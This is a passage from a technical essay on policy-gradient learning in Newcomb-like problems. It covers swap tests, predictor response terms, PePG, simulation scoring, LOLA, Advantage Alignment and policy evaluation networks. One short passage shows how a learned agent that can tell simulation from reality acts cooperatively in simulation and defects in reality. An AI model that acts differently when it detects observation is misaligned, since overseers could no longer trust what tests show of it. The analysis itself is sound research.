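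Telling the predictors apart also requires the within-run difference, because a seed-sharing predictor produces exactly the same four means. The average return depends on how often the box is full and how often the agent two-boxes, not on whether the two coincide.

| Predictor | Within-run difference | Acting policy alone | Policy shown alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter-reading or simulating | $-5$ | $-5$ | $+10$ | $+5$ |
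| Seed-sharing | $+5$ | $-5$ | $+10$ | $+5$ |
| Action-reading, $\alpha=0.9$ | $+3$ | $+3$ | 0 | $+3$ |
| Old copy ($p=0.5$) with current seed | $+3.3$ | $-5$ | 0 | $-5$ |
| Category label only | $-5$ | $-5$ | 0 | $-5$ |

If the first and last columns of numbers agree, the estimator is right and the learner needs no correction, whatever the predictor reads. If they disagree, the two middle columns help to locate the cause. The old copy's within-run difference is 3.3 in this table because the engineer measures it at $p=0.4$ and $p=0.6$; it would be 5 at $p=0.5$.

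If the within-run difference is higher than the slope for the acting policy alone, the forecast and the action share a source of randomness. The engineer can then repeat the two matched cells with a separate seed for the predictor. If the predictor had been sharing the seed, the within-run difference should fall from $+5$ to $-5$ without changing the mean returns.

Sometimes the engineer cannot show the predictor a different policy from the one that acts. The two matched cells still provide the joint change and the within-run difference, which the engineer can use to detect an error in the estimator but not to find its source.

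### How many rounds it takes

The joint change is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because it is small compared with the noise in a single round. At $p=0.4$ and at $p=0.6$, the opaque box contributes $100\times0.24=24$ to the variance of a return and the sure amount contributes $25\times0.24=6$, for a total of 30. With $n$ rounds per cell, the difference between two cell means has a standard error of $\sqrt{60/n}$. For this to be a quarter of the expected change of 1, $n$ must be 960, or 3,840 rounds for all four cells.

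The same data give a much more precise estimate of the within-run difference. A matched cell of 960 rounds at $p=0.4$ contains about 384 one-boxing and 576 two-boxing rounds, and the difference between their means has a standard error of about 0.32. A true value of $-5$ would be more than 15 standard errors from zero.

Reusing random numbers reduces the number of rounds needed. If the agent gets the same list of draws in every cell, and the predictor gets a second list that also stays the same, most rounds have identical outcomes in the two matched cells and cancel when the cells are compared. About 320 rounds per cell then give the same precision. The two lists must be independent of each other, or the engineer will have introduced a shared seed. This method is unsuitable for testing whether the environment's normal handling of seeds links the agent to the predictor.

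Using policies that are further apart also reduces the number of rounds needed. With $p=0.2$ and $p=0.8$, the joint change is 3 and about 71 rounds per cell are enough. But the slope is then an average over a wide interval, which can hide a reversal within that interval.

With 1,000,000 in the opaque box and 1,000 in the other, the joint change between 0.4 and 0.6 is almost 200,000, and fewer than 200 rounds per cell would reveal it. But large prizes also make the test harder, because the sure 1,000 is tiny compared with the swings from the opaque box. It's better to record whether the box was full and analyse that directly. Even then, distinguishing $r=0.001$ from zero at $p=0.5$, at four standard errors, takes about 16 million rounds. Since the estimator changes sign at $r=0.001$, the test can't determine the direction of learning when $r$ is very close to that value, and the learner's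 own updates would be just as noisy.

### What the swap test can miss

The test compares policies a finite distance apart, so it can detect a threshold that no gradient would reveal. With the earlier predictor that fills the box exactly when $p$ is at least 0.5, the four means are 3 and 2 when it reads 0.4, and 13 and 12 when it reads 0.6. The joint slope is $+45$, although the local slope at both policies is $-5$. If the engineer had chosen 0.6 and 0.8, the policy shown to the predictor would have made no difference. Repeating the test at several values of $p$, and with narrower gaps where the result looks extreme, guards against both misleading slopes and missed thresholds.

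A predictor may also take time to respond to a policy change, because it refreshes its copy of the agent only once a day, say, or learns about the agent from other people's reports. If each batch of rounds ends before the predictor updates, the policy shown will seem to have no effect. The engineer should wait for the update before collecting data, and record how long it took.

A neural network has no single $p$ to set, but the engineer can instead compare the current parameters $\theta$ with $\theta+\delta g$, where $\delta$ is a small step. Here $g$ is the learner's raw score-function estimate, averaged over many rounds, before an optimiser such as Adam rescales it. If $g$ is an accurate gradient, the return should rise by about $\delta\|g\|^2$ when the engineer changes both the acting policy and the policy shown to the predictor. This tests only one direction in a space that may have billions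 of dimensions, but it is the direction in which the learner is about to move.

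## Adding the missing gradient term when the predictor is known

An engineer who knows how the predictor works can calculate the response term and add it to the ordinary gradient estimate. If the predictor applies a formula to $\theta$, the engineer can differentiate the formula. If the predictor runs the policy to simulate an action, the engineer can treat that action as one more sampled action. If the predictor is a learner, the engineer can differentiate its learning step. Each method can push the policy in the wrong direction if the engineer is wrong about how the predictor works.

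### Differentiating the predictor's formula

Basu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, extend the policy gradient theorem to environments whose transitions and rewards depend on the policy. They keep the start-state distribution fixed. Their theorem says that $\nabla J(\theta)$ equals

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\nabla\log P_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big)+\nabla R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big].$$

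The part with the score of the action is the action term, which is the ordinary policy gradient. The rest is the response term, in which $\nabla\log P_\theta$ accounts for changes in the environment's transitions and $\nabla R_\theta$ for changes in its rewards. The older likelihood-ratio formula already allowed for both pieces, so the main novelty is the PePG algorithm, which Basu and colleagues build on the theorem, and their analysis of its convergence.

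The transition part of the theorem needs a correction. It multiplies the score of the transition by the advantage $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, which doesn't depend on the next state. The score averages to zero over next states, so the product does too, and the printed theorem loses the entire effect of $\theta$ on the transitions. For example, suppose Newcomb's problem begins with a dummy step that offers only one action, after which the environment moves to a full box with probability $p$. A lone action has an advantage of zero, so the printed transition part is zero, when it should be $+10$ per unit of $p$. The correct weight is the sampled return from that step onwards minus the value of $s_t$. PePG's estimator uses sampled returns, so it avoids the problem.

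In the one-step version of the running example, the predictor's response to the policy affects the reward. One-boxing pays $10p$ on average and two-boxing pays $10p+5$, so $\nabla R_\theta$ is 10 per unit of $p$ for either action. Adding this to the action term of $-5$ gives the true slope of $+5$. The learner can't estimate the 10 from its own payoffs at a fixed $p$, so the designer has to supply the formula $10p$.

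A formula may also describe a response that builds up over time. Basu and colleagues give the example of a bank whose approval rate affects the credit scores of later applicants. If $\mu_t$ is the mean score and $h(\theta,\mu_t)$ the approval rate, then

$$\mu_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\mu_t+\beta f\big(h(\theta,\mu_t)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the speed of the response. The mean settles where $\mu=f(h(\theta,\mu))$, and differentiating both sides gives the eventual response for a single parameter:

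$$\frac{d\mu}{d\theta}=\frac{f'\,\partial h/\partial\theta}{1-f'\,\partial h/\partial\mu}.$$

Differentiating only the next update gives $\beta f'\,\partial h/\partial\theta$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $f'\,\partial h/\partial\mu=0.5$, this is a twentieth of the eventual response. The engineer must therefore decide how many future updates to account for, even with a perfect formula.

### What PePG assumes and achieves

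PePG repeatedly collects runs, fits a critic and takes a step along its estimate of the full gradient. To get exact expressions for $\nabla\log P_\theta$ and $\nabla R_\theta$, Basu and colleagues assume a softmax policy with one parameter $\theta_{s,a}$ for each state and action, and a special kind of environment. The reward is $\xi\theta_{s,a}$, clipped to a fixed range, so inside that range its gradient is the constant $\xi$. The probability of moving to $s'$ after action $a$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta_{s',a}\psi(s'))$ for some known feature $\psi\ge 0$.

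A predictor that reads the policy's parameters directly is an odd model. Adding the same number to every parameter of a state leaves a softmax policy unchanged, but in this environment it changes the rewards. A learner could get more reward by increasing its parameters without behaving any differently. A predictor designed to track behaviour would respond to the action probabilities, and the engineer would differentiate through those.

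The paper's expression for the transition gradient is also never negative, which can't be right because a score must average to zero. An engineer who differentiates a predictor by hand can test the result by computing the score of each recorded forecast with $\theta$ frozen and checking that the average is close to zero.

Basu and colleagues say that PePG converges to performatively optimal policies, but they prove a weaker result. In smooth environments, the best policy found during training falls short of the optimum by at most $\epsilon$ plus an error that more training doesn't remove. The number of iterations grows in proportion to $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|^2/\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3$, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. In the special environment above, the remaining error is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$. With bounded rewards, the gap between the best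 and worst possible returns is of the same order, so the bound may exclude very little.

We can put numbers on this for the running example. The general bound contains a leftover of at least

$$\frac{1+\text{Cov}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(L_r+L_P R_{\max}),$$

where Cov measures how much the current policy neglects what the best policy would do, and is never below 1. $L_r$ and $L_P$ measure how strongly the rewards and transitions respond to the policy. Here there is one step, so $\gamma$ and $L_P$ are zero, and $L_r=20$ because the rewards of both actions change by 10 per unit of $p$. The leftover is therefore at least 40, in a game where the best and worst policies differ by 5. Basu and colleagues suggest that such an error might be inherent to performative reinforcement learning. It isn't inherent in this example, since following the exact gradient leads to one-boxing. The bound is merely loose.

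The PePG experiment uses a gridworld that Mandal and colleagues introduced. A principal steers an actor across an 8 by 8 grid, and a follower can override each move. The follower plans its overrides in response to the principal's policy, so the environment depends on that policy. Over 1,000 iterations with 20 random seeds, PePG's average return rose from around 0 to about 18, while the version with an entropy bonus reached about 11. Two retraining methods designed to find stable policies showed no notable improvement, and one stayed near 0.

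There are a few reasons not to rely on this result. The largest cost in the description is 0.5 for entering a hazard cell. With $\gamma=0.9$, a discounted return built from the listed costs can't be much larger than 5 in magnitude, so the 18 must be on a different scale. The follower's planning doesn't fit the special environment either, and the paper doesn't explain how PePG obtained the gradients of its responses. Most importantly for our question, the comparison lacks an ordinary policy-gradient learner without the two extra parts, so PePG might have beaten the retraining methods because it is a policy-gradient method rather than because it includes the response term.

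### When the formula is wrong

An engineer who supplies $10p$ assumes the predictor reads $p$ exactly. If its accuracy is actually $c=0.6$, in the sense that Aryal and colleagues use, the response term is $10(2c-1)=2$ and the true slope is $-3$, but the corrected learner still follows a slope of $+5$. It learns to one-box and earns 6, while the uncorrected learner would have two-boxed and earned 9.

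The same correction also makes the gradient estimate wrong against an action-reading predictor, for which plain REINFORCE is already right. With $\alpha=0.6$, the true slope and the learner's estimate are both $-3$, and adding the correction of 10 changes the estimate to $+7$.

Small errors in the formula matter less. In the running example, any assumed response above 5 gives the right direction if the true response is also above 5. For a predictor with a threshold, though, even the correct formula gives a term of zero away from the jump.

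### Scoring the simulated action

A simulating predictor is easier to handle because its randomness comes from the agent's own policy. Let $a$ be the real action, $b$ the simulated one and $r(a,b)$ the payoff. The predictor uses fresh random numbers, so for a given $\theta$ the two actions are independent draws from the same policy, and

$$J(\theta)=\sum_a\sum_b\pi_\theta(a)\,\pi_\theta(b)\,r(a,b).$$

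Now differentiate. The product rule gives one sum with $\nabla\pi_\theta(a)$ and another with $\nabla\pi_\theta(b)$, and the log-derivative identity turns both into averages:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(a,b)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(b)\big)\Big].$$

Adding the score of the simulated action to that of the real one gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, provided $r$ doesn't depend on $\theta$ in some other way. The environment has to record $b$, and the engineer has to compute its score with the parameters the predictor ran. Neither step requires a formula for the predictor's decision rule. In the running example, the real action contributes $-5$ per unit of $p$ and the simulated one contributes $+10$.

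If a simulation lasts several steps, or the predictor runs several simulations, the engineer adds the score of every simulated action in its simulated state. For the predictor that takes the majority of three runs, the three extra scores together recover the missing gradient term, $60p(1-p)$. If that predictor reveals only its final prediction, the engineer can't see the individual actions but can still differentiate $3p^2-2p^3$, the probability that the box is full.

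The choice of baseline matters more here than in ordinary REINFORCE. These are the estimates per unit of $\theta$ at $p=0.5$, where the true gradient is $+1.25$:

| What multiplies the two scores | Average | Standard deviation in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Return | $+1.25$ | 5.4 |
| Return minus 7.5 | $+1.25$ | 1.25 |
| Return minus the average for that box (12.5 if full, 2.5 if empty) | $-1.25$ | 1.25 |

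A constant baseline removes most of the noise, but a critic that takes the box's contents as input cancels the correction, just as an exact state-value baseline cancels the start-state part of the response term. The learner then two-boxes as before, even though the code has no obvious error.

GRPO can fail in the same way. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation per prompt, so all the responses in the group face the same box. The simulated score is then the same for the whole group. It multiplies deviations from the group's mean, which add up to zero, so the correction vanishes in every batch. Running a separate simulation for each response or taking the baseline from other prompts would fix this.

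The method also assumes that the predictor runs the current policy. If it runs a fixed copy instead, changing $\theta$ has no effect on the box and the true slope is $-5$. When the agent still matches the copy, the plain estimator correctly gives $-5$, but the corrected estimate is $+5$.

It also matters whether the agent can recognise a simulation. Suppose some detail of the simulated scene gives it away, and the policy can one-box with probability $p_{\text{sim}}$ in simulation and $p_{\text{real}}$ in reality. The expected return is

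$$J=10p_{\text{sim}}+5(1-p_{\text{real}}).$$

Adding both scores still gives the correct gradient, and following it produces an agent that one-boxes in simulation, two-boxes in reality and earns 15. An engineer who wants the correction to produce one-boxing in reality therefore has to make simulation and reality indistinguishable to the policy.

### The absent-minded driver

If they do look the same, the simulation is in effect another choice by the same agent, which can't tell from memory which choice it is making. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein discussed a puzzle of this kind in 1997. A driver's route has two identical exits, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Since he can't tell the exits apart, he must continue with the same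 probability $p$ at each.

His expected payoff is $4p(1-p)+p^2$, with a slope of $4-6p$, so the best plan is to continue with probability $2/3$. If the two decisions had separate probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the payoff would be $4p_1(1-p_2)+p_1p_2$. When both probabilities equal $p$, the first decision contributes $4-3p$ to the slope and the second contributes $-3p$, which sum to $4-6p$.

Ordinary REINFORCE gets this right because the driver's log contains both decisions and REINFORCE adds their scores. If the log contained only the decision at the second exit, the estimate would be $-3p$, and the driver would learn to leave at every exit. It would then leave at the first one and get 0. A REINFORCE learner in Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor has much the same problem. The policy makes two decisions per round, but the training log leaves out the one that earns the agent the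 10.

This parallel is about how a gradient is calculated. It doesn't require the simulation to experience choosing, and it doesn't settle what the driver should believe about where he is.

### Counting the same action twice

When the predictor shares the agent's seed, the simulated action is the real action, so adding its score counts one draw twice. In the running example, the estimate becomes $+10$ instead of $+5$. If the seed is always shared, this only doubles the learning rate.

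Partial sharing is more of a problem. If the predictor shares the seed with probability $r$, the corrected estimate gives double weight to the shared rounds. With prizes $M$ and $K$, the real action contributes $Mr-K$ and the simulated one $M-Kr$, which add up to

$$(1+r)(M-K).$$

The sign is still right for every $r$, but only because the shared and unshared rounds have the same slope in Newcomb's problem.

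In the earlier coordination game, the corrected estimate can have the wrong sign if the predictor sometimes shares the agent's random seed. The players get 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$ and 0 if they differ, and the agent chooses $a$ with probability $q$. When the seed is shared, their choices always match and the expected payoff has slope 1 in $q$. When it isn't, the slope is $6q-2$. If the seed is shared half the time, the true slope is $3q-0.5$, but the corrected estimate, which adds the simulated score in every round, is $3q$. At $q=0.1$ these are $-0.2$ and $+0.3$, so the learner raises $q$ when it should lower it. If the log shows which rounds shared a seed, the engineer can avoid this error by adding the simulated score only in rounds that didn't.

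### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the running example, the response term is always 10 per unit of $p$, so a designer could almost get away with adding a constant. The prisoner's dilemma needs more care. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Let the other player be a copy of the agent that runs the same $\theta$ with its own random numbers, and let $p$ be the probability of cooperating. Then

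$$J(p)=3p^2+5p(1-p)+(1-p)^2=1+3p-p^2.$$

At a given $p$, the agent earns $3p$ on average by cooperating and $5p+(1-p)=4p+1$ by defecting. The difference, $-1-p$, is the action term. The agent averages $3p+5(1-p)=5-2p$ if the copy cooperates and $1-p$ if the copy defects. The difference, $4-p$, is the response term.

| $p$ | Action term | Response term | True slope | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
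| 0 | $-1$ | $+4$ | $+3$ | 1 |
| 0.5 | $-1.5$ | $+3.5$ | $+2$ | 2.25 |
| 1 | $-2$ | $+3$ | $+1$ | 3 |

The true slope of the expected reward is $3-2p$, which is positive for every $p$, so always cooperating is best. Plain REINFORCE learns to defect and ends up with a reward of 1 instead of 3. Its gradient with respect to $p$ favours defection most strongly when the policy is most cooperative. Adding the score of the copy's action supplies the missing term, $4-p$, at every $p$, without anyone having to derive it.

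There is another way to get the same gradient. The agent and its copy draw from the same policy, so we can swap the names of $a$ and $b$ in the second half of the estimator:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(a,b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(b)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r(b,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\big].$$

Here $r(b,a)$ is the copy's payoff. An engineer can therefore leave the scores unchanged and reward the agent with the sum of both players' payoffs, which helps when the training library makes extra scores hard to insert. The objective is still the agent's own return, even though the summed reward looks like training for altruism.

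All of this depends on the other player running the agent's own parameters. If the other player is instead a separate network that started with the same weights, changing the agent's $\theta$ does not change that network, so the response term is zero and $-1-p$ is the correct slope for the current round. The agent can then influence the other player only through what that player learns.

### Differentiating through another learner's update

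Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a way to include that influence, called LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the two players' parameters and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns. LOLA assumes that the other player is about to take an ordinary gradient step,

$$\Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{2}V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

where $\nabla_1$ and $\nabla_2$ are gradients with respect to $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. It then tries to maximise $V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$, the agent's return after that step. A first-order expansion gives the update

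$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\delta\Big[\nabla_1V^1+\eta\,\big(\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2\big)\,\nabla_2V^1\Big].$$

The first part is ordinary policy gradient with step size $\delta$. In the second, $\nabla_2V^1$ measures how much the agent gains when the other player's parameters change, and $\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2$ measures how the agent's parameters alter the direction of the other player's step. Foerster and colleagues estimate $\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2$ from samples by multiplying the return by the scores of both players. They ignore that $\nabla_2V^1$ also depends on $\theta_1$.

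For an example with a predictor, suppose that it fills the box with probability $\phi$ and trains $\phi$ to minimise the squared error between $\phi$ and the agent's action, counted as 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing. Treating $p$ and $\phi$ as the parameters, we have:

- The agent's return is $V^1=10\phi+5(1-p)$, so $\nabla_2V^1=10$.
- The predictor's next step is $2\eta(p-\phi)$, so raising $p$ by one unit raises that step by $2\eta$.

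LOLA's slope is therefore $-5+20\eta$. At $\eta=0.5$, the predictor moves $\phi$ to $p$ in one step, and LOLA recovers the full response of $+10$. At $\eta=0.05$, the predictor closes a tenth of the gap per step. LOLA then includes a response of 1 instead of 10 and moves the policy towards two-boxing, although the predictor would eventually converge to any fixed $p$.

Looking further ahead fixes this. After $n$ steps at a fixed $p$, the predictor has closed $1-0.9^n$ of the gap, so the response is $10(1-0.9^n)$, which first exceeds 5 at $n=7$. A return spanning many rounds could also capture the effect without LOLA, because this predictor learns from sampled actions.

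Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of $-1$ each for mutual cooperation and $-2$ each for mutual defection. Each policy could depend on what both players did in the previous round. With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents had an 81.0% probability of playing tit-for-tat (cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move), compared with 20.8% for pairs of ordinary gradient learners. The LOLA agents averaged $-1.06$ per round and the ordinary learners $-1.98$. With gradients estimated from samples, the LOLA agents had a 66.4% probability of playing tit-for-tat and averaged $-1.17$ per round.

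In the Coin Game, taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player points. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they collected were their own colour. The figure fell to about 60% when they had to infer each other's policies from behaviour.

LOLA's cooperation depends on the game being repeated. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma above, a separate learner gains 2 by defecting if the agent cooperates but only 1 if the agent defects, so cooperating strengthens the learner's incentive to defect. LOLA's correction is then $-\eta(4-p)$, which adds to the ordinary gradient's push towards defection. A copy's response to the same change contributed $+(4-p)$. Tit-for-tat works in the repeated game because a player can reward the other's cooperation in the next round.

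### Later methods without simulated updates

LOLA and several of its successors differentiate through an imagined update. LOQA, a later method, instead assumes that the other player chooses actions by a softmax over its own action values, as Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. Those values depend on how the agent behaves, so the other player's action probabilities depend on $\theta_1$, and the agent's gradient gains a term containing the score of the other player's action with respect to $\theta_1$. This term has the same form as the correction for a simulating predictor, but the probabilities come from a model of a player pursuing its own interests rather than from the agent's policy.

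Duque and colleagues simplify this further. Their method, Advantage Alignment, replaces the agent's advantage $A^1_t$ with

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the other player's advantage and $\beta$ reflects how strongly that player favours higher-valued actions. If the agent's past advantages add up to a positive number, the extra term favours actions that benefit the other player. If they add up to a negative number, it favours actions that hurt the other player. The result is close to tit-for-tat, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that is roughly what the trained agents play. In the Coin Game, they cooperate with each other and with a player that always cooperates, and a player that always defects can't exploit them.

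The only scores in the formula are the agent's own, so it can be used in PPO as a modified advantage. It no longer needs the other player's parameters or second derivatives, but it needs an estimate of the other player's advantages, which Duque and colleagues get by training a critic on that player's rewards. They also prove that LOLA's correction takes a similar form under a strong condition on the other player's scores.

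Advantage Alignment would not help in the running example. With only one decision per round, there are no earlier advantages to add up, so the extra term is zero and the learner two-boxes. Duque and colleagues prove more generally that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. Mutual defection is such an equilibrium in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but an agent playing against a copy needs to leave it. At mutual defection, the score of the copy's action contributes $+4$ per unit of $p$, which outweighs the action term of $-1$.

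## Estimating the missing term from data gathered under several policies

Every correction in the previous section uses some knowledge of the predictor. An engineer who lacks that knowledge has to estimate the predictor's response by changing the policy it reads and collecting data under each version. Data from a single policy isn't enough. Suppose the agent plays the running example with $p$ frozen at 0.5. One predictor reads $p$ and fills the box with that probability, while another ignores the agent and tosses a fair coin. Their logs have exactly the same statistics, but the true slope is $+5$ with the first predictor and $-5$ with the second.

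Training already gathers data under several policies, because every update changes $p$. The log of a whole training run therefore often contains information about the response, and some learners use that information without being designed to.

### Critics trained on old data

Many actor-critic methods, such as soft actor-critic, keep past experience in a replay buffer and train the critic on random samples from it. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) point out in *Policy Evaluation Networks* that the critic therefore learns from many past policies without a record of which policy produced each transition. In a Markov decision process, this does not distort the critic's estimate of an action's reward, since the average reward for the action is the same under every policy. It does distort the estimate when a predictor reads the policy's parameters, because the average reward then depends on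 the policy.

Let $p$ vary across the pooled rounds with mean $m$ and variance $\text{Var}(p)$. The pooled rounds then show the same link between one-boxing and full boxes as Neal's mixed population:

$$P(\text{full}\mid\text{one-box})=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}=m+\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{m},\qquad P(\text{full}\mid\text{two-box})=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-p]}=m-\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{1-m}.$$

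The two probabilities differ by $\text{Var}(p)/(m(1-m))$. With a prize $M$ and a sure amount $K$, the pooled critic's value for one-boxing therefore exceeds its value for two-boxing by

$$M\,\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{m(1-m)}-K.$$

| Policies in the buffer | $\text{Var}(p)/(m(1-m))$ | One-boxing minus two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Only $p=0.5$ | 0 | $-5$ |
| $p$ spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | $-1.67$ |
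| Half 0.05, half 0.95 | 0.81 | $+3.1$ |
| Half always two-box, half always one-box | 1 | $+5$ |

If one-boxing counts as 1 and two-boxing as 0, the variance of the action over the whole buffer is $m(1-m)$, and $\text{Var}(p)$ is the part that comes from differences between policies. Let $\kappa$ be the fraction $\text{Var}(p)/(m(1-m))$. Then $M\kappa-K=\kappa(M-K)+(1-\kappa)(-K)$, so the pooled critic's estimate is a weighted average of the true slope and the action term. In the running example, the estimate favours one-boxing when $\kappa$ exceeds 0.5. With Nozick's amounts, $\kappa$ only has to exceed 0.001. A standard deviation of 0.016 in $p$ around a mean of 0.5 is enough, and almost any replay buffer would contain more variation than that.

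In the running example, a learner is unlikely to gather data that corrects its critic this way. If it starts at $p=0.5$ and drifts towards two-boxing, its buffer covers only values of $p$ between 0 and 0.5. Even if it covers them evenly, $\kappa$ is 1/9 and the critic still favours two-boxing by 3.9. The correction also doesn't last. Suppose the buffer holds rounds from $p=0.05$ and $p=0.95$, and the learner now stays at 0.95. As new rounds replace old ones, $\kappa$ shrinks, and the critic favours two-boxing again once rounds from $p=0.05$ make up less than about 6% of the buffer.

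The critic's estimate can also include a response that does not exist. If the share of full boxes at policy $p$ is $f(p)$, the same algebra gives a difference of $M\,\text{Cov}(p,f)/(m(1-m))-K$, and the covariance can be nonzero even if the predictor reads nothing. For example, if the share of full boxes rises from 0.05 to 0.95 for outside reasons while $p$ rises in step over the same range, the critic's estimate is $+3.1$, although the true slope is $-5$. Every method that compares policies deployed at different times has this weakness. Deploying the policies in random order guards against it.

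### Importance weighting brings the old error back

Importance weighting, which PPO uses within a batch, weights each old round by the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. If the old policy one-boxes with probability $p$ and the current policy with probability $q$, the weight is $q/p$ for one-boxing and $(1-q)/(1-p)$ for two-boxing.

Among one-boxing rounds, the weighted share with a full box is now

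$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p\cdot\frac{q}{p}\cdot p\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p\cdot\frac{q}{p}\big]}=\frac{q\,m}{q}=m,$$

and the same calculation for two-boxing also gives $m$. The weights have cancelled the tendency of one-boxing rounds to come from policies with a high $p$. One-boxing is worth $10m$ and two-boxing $10m+5$, so the difference returns to $-5$ for any mixture of policies.

The predicted return from the weighted data is also wrong: it is $10m+5(1-q)$ for policy $q$. For the even mix of 0.05 and 0.95, the prediction is 5 for always one-boxing and 10 for always two-boxing, the reverse of the true values. As in PPO, the weights leave out the change in the boxes' contents, which the engineer doesn't know.

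This gives a simple check for one-step problems. If the reward for an action doesn't depend on the policy, weighted and unweighted averages estimate the same action values. If the two averages differ by more than noise on the same log, rewards depended on which policy was in force, or on something that changed along with it. The check requires the probability of each action at the time the agent took it. It is also noisy when policies differ a lot. For example, a one-boxing round logged at $p=0.05$ gets a weight of 19 when reused at $q=0.95$.

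### Regressing the return on the policy

A method designed to estimate the missing term keeps the policy label that the pooled critic discards. The simplest version records $p$ with each round's return and fits a line. In the running example, the line is $5+5p$, which has the correct slope. With about 100 rounds, each at a different $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the slope is four standard errors from zero. The swap test, which compared $p=0.4$ with $p=0.6$, needed 1,920 rounds for the same precision. The wider range helps this much only because the return in this example is linear in $p$.

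Bell and colleagues point to a more general form of this idea at the end of their paper, citing the networks of Harb and colleagues. In principle, a function that predicts the expected return of a whole policy avoids the problems that Bell and colleagues found in value-based learners, though they add that it remains to be seen whether this is practical.

A *policy evaluation network* takes a policy as its input and predicts the distribution of its returns. Feeding in all the policy's weights would make the input very large, so Harb and colleagues use a fingerprint: they show the policy a few artificial states $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_n$ and pass its action probabilities in those states to the network. Training adjusts both the network's weights $w$ and the artificial states, called probing states, to bring the predicted distribution close to the recorded one. If $\psi_i$ is the predicted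 probability that the return falls in the $i$-th of several equal ranges, and $c_i$ is the middle of that range, the estimated expected return and the policy update are

$$\hat J(\theta)=\sum_i c_i\,\psi_i\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde s_1),\dots,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde s_n);\,w\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\hat J(\theta).$$

The update needs no new data. If the predictor had read the parameters of each policy in the training set while that policy was acting, the recorded returns include the predictor's response, and the gradient accounts for it.

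Collecting the training set takes many runs. For Cart Pole, a simulated pole-balancing task, Harb and colleagues generated 1,000 random policies and ran each for 100 episodes. They discarded every policy that averaged more than 30 points out of 100, to test whether the network could lead to better policies than those it was trained on. After 100 steps of gradient ascent, policies with a single layer scored around 70. Policies with a hidden layer came close to the maximum after 400 steps when the network used the fingerprint, but the method failed when the network was given the raw weights instead. For Swimmer, a simulated worm, they used 2,000 policies with 500 runs each, a million runs in all. They then used the network to improve five policies, all of which scored above published results for three leading algorithms.

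These were all ordinary Markov decision processes, in which the policy gradient theorem holds, so the experiments test whether gradient ascent works on a learned map from policies to returns, but not whether the map captures a predictor's response. Harb and colleagues describe their gradient as low in variance but biased. In a small problem where they could calculate the exact gradient, 20 training policies were enough to reproduce it well except around the edges of the policy space. That exception matters for Newcomb's problem because always one-boxing lies on the edge. Harb and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps and checking the real return from time to time. These checks would also catch a policy that has moved beyond the training data.

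### Where the gradient has to pass

*Parameter-Based Value Functions* (2020) extends the idea to critics that take $\theta$ and the current state, written $V(s,\theta)$ and $Q(s,a,\theta)$. An agent can train these critics from individual steps, as it would an ordinary critic, instead of waiting for runs to end.

Such a critic leaves room for a mistake. In the running example, a perfect one would learn $Q(\text{one-box},p)=10p$ and $Q(\text{two-box},p)=10p+5$. The expected return is the average of $Q$ over the policy's actions, so its derivative has two parts:

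$$\frac{dJ}{dp}=\underbrace{10p-(10p+5)}_{-5}+\underbrace{p\cdot10+(1-p)\cdot10}_{+10}.$$

The second part comes from differentiating the critic with respect to its policy input. An engineer who puts the new critic into a standard actor-critic program will probably lose this part, because standard programs treat the critic's output as a constant when they update the policy. The learner then still two-boxes, even though its critic contains all the information needed to avoid this.

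The fingerprint also ignores weight changes that don't affect the policy's actions in the probing states. This is an advantage if the predictor responds to behaviour, because many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, as *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) explains. If the predictor responds to the weights themselves, for example by comparing the file with a known version, two policies with the same fingerprint can have different returns, and the critic can only predict an average. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) learns the probing states along with the critic by minimising squared prediction error, so the states can move towards situations that matter for the return, but the fingerprint still records only behaviour.

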